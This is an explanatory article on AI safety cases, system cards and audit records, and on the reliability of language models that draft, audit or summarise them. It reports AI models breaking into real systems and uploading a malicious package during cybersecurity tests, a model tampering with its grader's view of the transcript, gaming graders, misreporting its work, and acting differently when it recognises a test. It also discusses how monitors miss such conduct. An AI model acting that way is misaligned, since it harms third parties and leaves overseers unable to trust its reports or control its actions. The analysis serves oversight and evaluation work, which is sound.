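# AI safety documents written or checked by machines, and how far they can be relied on

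## What AI safety documents are and where machines now write or check them

AI safety documents are the reports, arguments, files and logs in which the makers of an AI system set out what it can do, how they tested it and why they think it is safe enough to use. Some are published, some go to regulators, and many stay inside the company. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help by running tests and storing the results, drafting text, commenting on finished documents, and summarizing long records for decision-makers. Anyone who relies on such a document therefore has to ask both whether the system is safe and whether the language model did its part correctly.

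### Four kinds of document

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for a model that answers questions about train times therefore does not carry over to the same model with access to a bank's payment system.

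The developer of a system writes its safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so. The case is written for whoever can stop the project. In the nuclear industry that is usually a regulator, while in AI companies it has so far mostly been the company's own management.

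OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation, called a safety case, for any frontier run of reinforcement learning to continue. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers should review each case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them should be able to veto the run. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines covered only this stage of training, not deployment.

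Seven weeks later, on November 18, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, along with a safety review that a model must pass before staff use it and again before its public release. Given what the company had conceded in September, its safety cases may well be looser than a nuclear regulator would accept.

A system card is the report a laboratory publishes with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released with stricter and looser safeguards) is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from skill at cyberattacks to the model's welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. The company also publishes a periodic risk report that covers all its models and describes the safeguards in depth, so each system card only has to explain what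 the new model changes.

Anthropic publishes its system cards alongside its models, so outsiders see them too late to influence the release. Customers can still use a card to decide whether to adopt the model, and critics can use it to decide whether to object. One experienced reader, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he has read so many system cards that he now concentrates on what is new in each.

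"Technical documentation" is a legal term in the EU AI Act, which requires it for high-risk AI systems, including software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The company that provides the system must write a file on its design, testing and risk control before putting it on the market, and keep the file current. The main outside readers are the authorities who decide whether the system may stay on the market, and the public does not normally see the file. General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT come under a separate part of the Act and, in the United States, a Californian transparency law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with both laws in mind.

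All of these documents draw on audit records, which are the transcripts, logs, scores and summaries that testing or monitoring of an AI system produces and that someone keeps as evidence. Software writes most of them. People writing the other documents use them, as do investigators after an accident, who need to know what the system did and in what order. They are also used for more urgent decisions, such as whether to halt a training run tonight. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's September guidelines include advice to keep transcripts of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them by accident and no agent can alter them to hide what it did.

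### A small safety case

Safety cases have three parts: claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is an assertion, evidence is the test or record that supports it, and the argument is the reason why that support is enough.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, M. Its top claim is that releasing M does not make it easier for an untrained person to make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer needs a narrower claim that can be tested, and it chooses the sub-claim that M gives novices no significant practical help. It argues that a lack of practical laboratory skill holds untrained people back, so a model that does not help with that does not help much at all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a published experiment, provides the evidence for the sub-claim.

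In a randomized controlled trial, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to work with only the internet and 77 to work with the internet plus the best language models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

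To keep the comparison fair, the researchers registered the plan beforehand, blocked AI tools for the internet group, and had two couriers collect the samples under code names so that the scorers did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, which fell just short of statistical significance. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues added a statistical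 model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62. They concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially raise the share of novices who completed complex procedures but brought a modest benefit. The first half of that conclusion would support the case for M.

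Engineers often draw such a case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each kind of statement has its own shape, and arrows link each statement to whatever supports it. Claims branch downwards into sub-claims until every branch ends in evidence.

| Element in GSN | Shape | In the case for M |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (the top claim) | Rectangle | Releasing M does not make it easier for an untrained person to make a biological weapon |
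| Context | Rounded rectangle | Who counts as untrained; which version of M, with which safeguards |
| Strategy (the argument) | Parallelogram | Argue from the practical help that M gives in the laboratory |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Lack of practical skill is what holds untrained people back |
| Goal (the sub-claim) | Rectangle | M gives novices no significant practical help |
| Solution (the evidence) | Circle | The trial by Hong and colleagues |

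Authors using the notation must write down an assumption that an ordinary report might leave unstated, but the assumption may still be false. A diagram can also be tidy even though the evidence in the circle at the bottom does not support the claim in the rectangle above it.

Reviewers look for such failures by raising defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. One defeater is that people in the internet group may have secretly used AI during the trial. Hong and colleagues asked about this in an exit survey. Four of the 76 admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions, so the case can record both the doubt and its answer. Another defeater is harder to answer. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, whereas a real attacker would have to find both, and M might be good at helping with that.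 The trial didn't test this, so its results can't settle the doubt. The case needs either more evidence, added as a new branch, or a narrower top claim.

They can also change the argument. Anthropic has a similar threshold for its own models, based on whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Out of caution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed this threshold, and argues from safeguards instead of arguing that the model falls below it. The safeguards are classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time, checks on who gets an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low "but still not negligible", a more guarded claim than the one for M.

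Claims in real safety cases can also concern the model's own conduct. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in work the company described as complementing its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while in use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Each claim would need its own branches of argument and its own evidence, largely from transcripts and training data in quantities no team could read unaided.

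### Where machines come in

Machines can take on four roles in this work. They can produce the records, as when Anthropic tests Claude's skill at online manipulation on simulated users that Claude also plays. Anthropic called the latest result inconclusive, partly because no humans took part. Machines can draft documents, and safety engineers have already prompted language models to turn a system description into a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). They can review documents, as Claude does in Anthropic's system card, where the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". They can also summarise material for a human reader or decide what that reader sees. At OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, investigative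 agents read a model's full transcript and judge whether a person needs to step in.

The harm an error does depends on the machine's role. If a machine makes a faulty record, the error passes into every document that cites it, and even a careful author may have no way of noticing. People can at least inspect a bad draft. A summary is riskier than a draft because its readers have usually decided not to read the original, and people tend to check a machine's output less than they would a colleague's (automation bias).

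Drafting raises a separate difficulty because developers write safety cases both to persuade a decision-maker, such as a manager with a veto, that the system is safe enough and to show that they understand it. For persuasion, it hardly matters whether a person or a model wrote the text, as long as the claims are true and the evidence supports them. A model may even produce a clearer document, but it can write just as fluently for a bad case.

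A safety case written by hand can be a sign that its writers understand the problem. To write the case for M, somebody has to work out what really stops a novice, read the trial closely enough to learn what the researchers left out, and narrow the top claim to fit. A machine draft with the same content could come from a team that spent months on the question or from a single prompt, so it doesn't show that anyone did this work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants the managers in charge of a training run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Those managers have good reason to find out whether the team did the work, and the easiest way is to ask the team to explain, without the document in front of them, why the trial supports the claim.

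## Producing the records: audits, transcript scans and monitoring summaries made by models

The biology trial in the case for M was small enough for people to check every result. That is harder with evidence about a model's own conduct, because a model might deceive a user or try to leave its test environment only once in thousands of sessions, and some sessions last more than a day. Developers therefore give most of the work to other models, which set up the situations, score what happened, or read the logs and pick out the few that a person should see. Anthropic described three such procedures in 2026, and each has weaknesses that a reader of the finished safety document would not notice.

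### The automated behavioural audit

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it put the model through what it calls an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic gives the steps in the model's system card:

1. Anthropic keeps a list of about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. In some, a user wants help with something harmful. Others give the tested model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and others are routine work.
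2. An investigator model takes a description and acts it out. It writes the standing instructions that the tested model sees, plays the user, and invents tools along with their results. It can also write some of the tested model's earlier replies, to see whether the model carries on in the same vein. When one approach leads nowhere it can rewind, so a session may hold dozens of conversations.
3. A separate judge model reviews the tested model's behaviour and scores it on several dozen dimensions, from flattery to help with fraud.
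4. Anthropic averages the scores and compares them with those of earlier models.

Some sessions use a real, isolated computer instead of invented tools, and some of those start from work that Anthropic's staff did with Claude.

Anthropic ran the whole list twice, with a different investigator each time, for about 2,600 sessions in total. One investigator was Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The other was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards, which Anthropic expected to be good at drawing out misuse. The two generally agreed, and no tested model did significantly better than another with one investigator and significantly worse with the other. This gives some protection against one investigator's quirks, but both are Claude models and may overlook the same things. Petri, a smaller public tool, helps with this because Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and the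 UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran it with investigators from two companies and judges from three. Opus 4.8 did better than other publicly available models on nearly all of its six measures.

In the audit, Opus 4.8 scored much better overall than Opus 4.7, but it still occasionally gave substantial help to simulated users who wanted to develop biological weapons. These users did not need elaborate trickery to get this help. Anthropic relies on safeguards outside the model to block such requests.

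People wrote most of the scenarios, and experts spent over a hundred hours on the alignment assessment as a whole. But Anthropic's account of the audit does not compare the judge's scores with human scores for the same sessions. The 95% confidence intervals in the charts show how far the averages might move if Anthropic ran more sessions of the same kind. A judge that is always too lenient about one kind of behaviour would produce a wrong average with a narrow interval.

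The number of sessions also limits how well rare behaviours can be detected. If a behaviour never appears in 2,600 independent sessions, we can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 870 sessions like those. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would most likely not appear. The estimate also covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

On July 24, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on its audit, with better scores than earlier models including Claude Mythos 5. Six days later it disclosed that three Claude models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs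 of the real world and that had no solution within the permitted scope.

### Summaries of training transcripts

Developers learn much of what they know about a new model before anyone uses it from reinforcement learning, which leaves a transcript of every task the model attempts. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand of these transcripts from across much of the training. It then used tools based on recursive summarisation, in which a model summarises a long text piece by piece and then summarises the summaries. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the summaries and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour in each one was. Several researchers read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

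They found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the point of the task. Sometimes it guessed what a hidden test would catch and tailored its answer to that guess. Sometimes it presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. In a sample of 300,000 transcripts, 0.1% is 300 cases. A researcher opening transcripts at random would have to read about a thousand to come across one, so it's hard to see how people could have found this pattern without a model reading the transcripts. Anthropic called the speculation the most concerning trend in the model's training, but its comparison with earlier models rested on anecdote. The evidence that the behaviour occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has become more common.

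The weak point is that Opus 4.7 rated the summaries rather than the transcripts. If a summary leaves out a detail, neither the model nor a researcher reading the summary can take it into account. Researchers who open the transcript behind an alarming summary will notice any exaggeration, but they are much less likely to notice when a summary makes a strange transcript sound routine, because nothing prompts them to open it. A developer can estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of the transcripts whose summaries the model rated as unremarkable.

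A transcript summary also covers only what the model wrote down. When Anthropic examined Opus 4.8's internal activity, it found signs of unwritten reasoning about graders in a small but "nonnegligible" fraction of episodes. After Claude reviewed the draft assessment, Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of whether the model games its training.

The tested model can even interfere with what the reading model sees. Anthropic's automated monitoring, which covers most of the internal traffic to its models, found a case in which a grading model was supposed to stop Opus 4.8 from finishing its work too early. The grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 opened the script that controlled the grader, decided that the grader was wrong to reject its solution, and planned to stop writing the word "failed" and print enough passing test results to push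 the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare, but anyone who uses a model's verdict on a transcript as evidence should still find out how much of the transcript the model read.

### The search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake.

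To find those cases, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to search them because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. The missing transcripts mattered more here than any misreading of the ones the agent searched.

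Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which it described in a fuller account in September. The search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and records of reinforcement learning. A first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total, that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude read those, identified the four known incidents again, and found no others of similar or worse severity.

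Either step could still have missed an incident. If a model reached an outside system without leaving an address in the transcript, for instance by installing a package by name, the filter would miss it. Claude might also wrongly judge a flagged transcript harmless.

People did their most careful checking on the incidents themselves. Staff studied the first three in depth, using several methods, but gave the fourth only a preliminary assessment. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. Preparing records for METR had already revealed one gap in the search.

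### What four out of four is worth

Recall, the share of real incidents that a search finds, is the quantity that matters, but four known incidents are too few to measure it well, even when the search finds all four.

Call the scan's true recall *r* and treat each incident as an independent test. The chance that the scan finds all four is then *r* multiplied by itself four times. To find the lowest recall that is still reasonably compatible with four successes, set that chance at 5% and solve for *r*:

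*r*⁴ = 0.05, so *r* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

A scan that misses slightly more than half of incidents would still find all four of these incidents about one time in twenty, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the scan's recall is about 47%.

Even the 47% lower bound may be too high. Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it built the wider scan, and if it designed or adjusted the scan around them, finding them again is weak evidence that the scan would find other incidents. All four also happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner, and in each a misconfiguration had left internet access open. If they amount to one test of the scan instead of four, the lower bound drops to 5%.

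A developer can better measure a scan's recall with a seeded-error test, which means planting incidents in the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds. With 29 planted incidents, the scan would have to find all of them to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%. The incidents should be planted by people who did not build the scan, and should include kinds of escape that nobody has seen yet.

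### How many alerts would be real

Because real incidents are so rare, a scan with high recall can still produce far more false alarms than real finds. Suppose, as an illustration, that one in a million of the 9.2 million transcripts contains a real incident, and that the model reading them catches 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the harmless transcripts. It would flag about 8 real incidents and about 920 harmless transcripts.

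| | Real incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 920 | 928 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,199,071 | 9,199,072 |
| Total | 9 | 9,199,991 | 9,200,000 |

The model wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in 10,000, yet fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes half an hour to check, the 928 alerts would take one person more than eleven working weeks. Half an hour may be too low, since the runs in the real incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 9,200 alerts, which would take one person more than two years to check.

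Another model can go through the alerts first, which saves time, but each additional pass loses some real incidents. If the second model also recognises 90% of them, and its mistakes are independent of the first model's, recall falls from 90% to 81%. The filter that chose the 9.2 million transcripts also misses some incidents, which lowers recall further. So when a safety document reports that a scan found no further incidents, its reviewer should ask how many alerts there were, and whether people or models dismissed them.

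### Taking the model's word for it

A developer that finds an incident still has to explain it, and Anthropic's first explanation was wrong. In July the company called the three break-ins closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. In its written reasoning, Claude had kept describing the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic inferred that Claude believed it was attacking practice targets.

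In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

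To test the July explanation, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reading the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences. In the other two cases, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, while an unreleased research model stopped once it realised its target was real.

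Anthropic's monitors had the same weakness as its July explanation. The company tested its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the three incidents. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, did better.

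A model's description of its own work can mislead people too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) recounts skimming some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed to have a bug, judging by the model's description, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code and the grader was right. Investigators working from transcripts should give more weight to commands and their results than to a model's commentary on them.

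The incidents led Anthropic to raise its risk rating before it revised its account of them. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low". It cited its August risk report and said the disclosures had made it less certain.

### When the model recognises the test

An accurate audit record can still mislead if the model behaved as it did because it knew it was being tested. To check for this with Opus 4.8, Anthropic took a sample of audit sessions and 89 real coding sessions from inside the company, and added a message at the end of each asking the model how likely it was that the conversation was synthetic. Opus 4.8 easily told the fully simulated sessions from the real ones, but had more trouble with those that ran on a real computer and started from real work. Anthropic attributed the model's ability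 to tell them apart to subtle habits of style and storytelling in model-written text, which are hard to remove even with extensive prompting. It also noted that a malicious model could pretend not to see the difference.

The UK AI Security Institute got a similar result with an early version of the same model. When asked, Opus 4.8 could reliably distinguish the institute's tests from records of real use. On a harder version of the task, which used synthetic reproductions of the same real tasks, it was right 79% of the time, level with Mythos Preview and up from 68% for Opus 4.7. These results show how well the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it was wondering about this during the tests, or that it would have behaved differently if it had been. The institute found no case of Opus 4.8 spontaneously sabotaging safety research, but advised reading its results cautiously,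 partly because of this problem.

Until the autumn of 2026, some evidence suggested that models behaved much the same whether or not they recognised a test. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Opus 4.8 that correspond to recognising a test, its behaviour changed only modestly. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this had so far had modest effects on its behaviour.

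The evidence on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is less comforting. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The new system card also includes a measure based on the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35%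 for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% can't be compared with the institute's 79%, which is the model's accuracy at sorting transcripts. The 43% is arguably more troubling, since it concerns choices the model made during the audit. But cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of whether those choices made Mythos 5.2 look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the audit scores.

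In an outside experiment, peralice took a task that offered an opportunity to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference with Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, chosen because it had given the clearest effect before. If the pattern holds more widely, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look more honest than it is.

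Recognising a test can also inflate the record of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test of finding obscure facts online and decrypted the answers. A score obtained that way does not measure how well the model searches.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that the company is making its tests more realistic, for example by starting them from real internal transcripts, and intends to keep other lines of argument alongside them. The writer of a safety case can enter "the model behaves the same when it recognises a test" in the diagram as an assumption, much as the case for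 M did with its own doubtful premise. For Opus 4.8, experiments on the model's internal signals offer some support for this assumption. For Fable 5.2, the writer would have to explain the drop from 34% to 7%.

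## Drafting a safety case with a language model, and how the result compares with human work

A safety case arranges records into claims and arguments. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, by Odu, Belle and Wang, reports that doing this by hand often takes several months for a complex system. Researchers have therefore tried using language models, with methods that differ mainly in how much guidance the model gets. These range from giving the model a single request to having people write out the rules of the argument for a logic program to apply. Most of the experiments concern vehicles and connected devices, but a safety case for a frontier AI model has the same parts.

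### A bare prompt

The simplest way to draft a safety case with a language model is to ask for one. Odu and colleagues did this for part of Baidu Apollo, open-source software for self-driving cars. They chose the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. They told GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to act as an assistant that builds assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation and to write the safety case as an outline, with dashes to mark the levels. They gave it no description of the component, no test results and no finished case to imitate. They ran the prompt five times because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

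The outlines were compared with a reference case, a human-written safety case for the same component, on three measures of text similarity. Each gives 1 for identical texts and a score near 0 for unrelated ones. Exact match measures word-for-word agreement. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the texts share. Semantic similarity turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists, so a paraphrase still scores well. The outlines averaged 0.014 on exact match, 0.01 on BLEU and 0.21 on semantic similarity, so they had very little in common with the reference case.

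That doesn't prove the outlines were bad, because engineers can argue for the same claim in different ways, and a model that doesn't know which way the researchers chose will rarely hit on it. For one risk, for example, Anthropic's argument relies on safeguards, while the case for M argues that novices lack practical skill. The bigger problem is that GPT-4o had no test results to work from, so it could only have cited ones it remembered from training or made up.

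### A pattern to fill in

Engineers can also start from patterns, which are reusable templates with placeholders for the details of a particular system. A pattern based on the case for M might begin "Releasing {model} does not make it easier for {kind of person} to {cause some harm}", followed by a strategy and a sub-claim that also contain placeholders.

*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and three others, describes a way to have a model fill in the gaps:

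1. The researchers collect patterns, and finished cases based on them, from published papers.
2. They rewrite each pattern as predicates, which are short formal statements of what the pattern contains and how its elements connect. An arrow from the goal G1 to the strategy S1 becomes something like "SupportedBy(G1, S1)".
3. They write a prompt containing the rules for reading predicates, an explanation of the notation, information about the system, and one pattern with its finished case as an example.
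4. The model fills in a new pattern and returns the case as structured text.

The same group built an online tool, described in *SmartGSN* (2024), that automates the method.

The researchers tried GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo with varying amounts of help, and used five human-written cases as references. Two of the researchers, both experienced in the notation, also rated forty cases from the most successful set-up for what they called reasonability. A case did well if it was useful and coherent and contained valid elements that the human experts had not thought of. The last criterion matters because a text-similarity score counts even valid additions to the reference case as mistakes.

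In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) later compared the structure of 185 of the cases GPT-4o wrote in these experiments with that of the human originals. They paired elements of the two cases by meaning and checked whether the arrows between paired elements agreed. The F1 score, which combines the share of the machine's arrows that matched the human ones with the share of the human arrows it reproduced, was 0.50 for these cases and 0.18 for a second set of 32 machine-written cases from other prompting experiments.

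Even the 0.50 is hard to interpret. The stored machine cases contained only the text of the elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add the arrows in a separate step, and the score partly measures that step. They also report that the machine cases matched 75% of the human elements in the first set and 99% in the second, and conclude that models reproduce the content of a case more reliably than its structure. But their formula sets no minimum similarity for a match, so the percentage seems to depend mostly on whether the machine case has enough elements to pair with the human ones. The machine cases averaged 17 elements against 24 in the human cases in the first set, and 16 against 11.5 in the second. The average similarity of the texts was only about 0.1 in the first set and 0.04 in the second.

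### Documents that engineers prepare first

A pattern gives the model the structure of the argument but no facts about the system. In their other experiment on Apollo, Odu and colleagues also supplied the facts, which took a good deal of ordinary safety engineering to produce. They listed five functions of the component, such as predicting an obstacle's future position, and put the word "wrongly" in front of each to get five malfunctions. They then described seven driving situations and arrived at four safety goals, one of which was to prevent rear-end collisions when the software misjudges how an obstacle stops or speeds up. Next they followed AMLAS, a published method for assuring machine-learning components that requires particular documents at each stage. The whole process produced sixteen artefacts, including descriptions of the car and its surroundings, safety requirements, and completed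 pieces of argument.

They wrote the reference case by hand from these artefacts. It has 38 elements, including 15 goals, 6 strategies and 5 solutions. They then had GPT-4o write the same case from a prompt containing material from the artefacts, the formalised pattern, an explanation of the notation and one worked example. The scores are averages over five runs.

| What GPT-4o received | Exact match | BLEU | Semantic similarity |
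|---|---|---|---|
| A bare prompt | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Artefacts, pattern, explanation of the notation and one example | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The improvement is large, but the prompt and the reference case came from the same artefacts, and the pattern in the prompt was the basic structure of the reference case. Much of the 0.82 may therefore come from copying. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could assemble a case from prepared parts, which would still save somebody work. Since all the extra material went in at once, the experiment doesn't show which part helped.

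Odu and colleagues asked whether a model could outperform human experts at this task, but similarity scores can't answer that, because the highest possible score goes to an exact copy of the experts' case. The scores can also miss errors that reverse the meaning. If a draft of the case for M dropped "no" from the sub-claim "M gives novices no significant practical help", all six remaining words and four of their five two-word sequences would still match the original.

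The reference case also has weaknesses. Two of the researchers reviewed its first draft on nine criteria, such as clarity, with 1 as the best mark. Their average marks were 1.33 and 1.22, with only moderate agreement on individual criteria. They then revised the draft, but none of Apollo's developers had reviewed it. One of the requirements behind the case is that the average error in the predicted positions of moving cars and pedestrians should stay within a millimetre, which no predictor could plausibly achieve. A draft that repeated this requirement would probably have scored higher than one that questioned it. The researchers also assumed, without checking, that the component had shown no erroneous behaviour in operation.

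### Retrieval from a company's own files

Most companies keep their design documents, test reports and internal records in different places, not as sixteen artefacts ready to put in a prompt, so somebody has to find the right page. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) gave that search to an AI agent.

Their test product was PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitoring system from a small company called Catalink. It has sensors and a camera, and it sends data over a network, so it comes under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements. The Act doesn't class it as an "important" or "critical" product, which means that Catalink assesses its own compliance. The agent drafts a case like this:

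1. Software cuts the company's documents into pieces of 3,000 characters, each overlapping the next by 500, and indexes them by meaning, so that a search can find a relevant passage that uses different words.
2. The agent receives one requirement from the Act and a description of the product of under 1,800 characters.
3. It searches the index, reads what comes back, and rewrites its queries until it decides that it has enough.
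4. It writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, in which each piece of evidence should name the document it came from.

The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model small enough for the researchers to run locally, so no confidential documents went to an outside provider.

The agent produced 70 cases for seven requirements. These contained 356 pieces of evidence, of which 307 (86.2%) pointed to a source document. Ikhwantri and colleagues call this figure citation coverage and say it measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct or the case valid. They treat the other 49 as a useful sign of gaps in Catalink's documentation. Some may be, but the agent may also have failed to find an existing document or made up plausible evidence with no basis. Somebody who knows the product would have to check all 49 to find out which.

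The study had no reference case, so it doesn't compare the 70 cases with human work. Two other figures in the abstract, an accuracy of 0.88 and an expert rating of 3.06 out of 5, apply to a separate, smaller model, not to the cases. The researchers trained that model to judge whether one statement supports another. Its accuracy was measured on 24 pairs of statements from an outside auditor's records. The expert rating is for the plausibility of the words the model highlighted as its reasons, as judged by PATROLIoT's product owner, who is also one of the paper's authors. The product owner considered 41.7% of the model's judgements technically correct.

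### Synthesis from explicit theories

In all these methods a language model chooses the steps of the argument, or at least the words that fill them, and a reviewer has to check each step from scratch. Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, is working with John Rushby of the research institute SRI International on a method that makes the steps explicit beforehand. Bloomfield (2025) explains in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* that people write theories, which a logic program uses to build the case.

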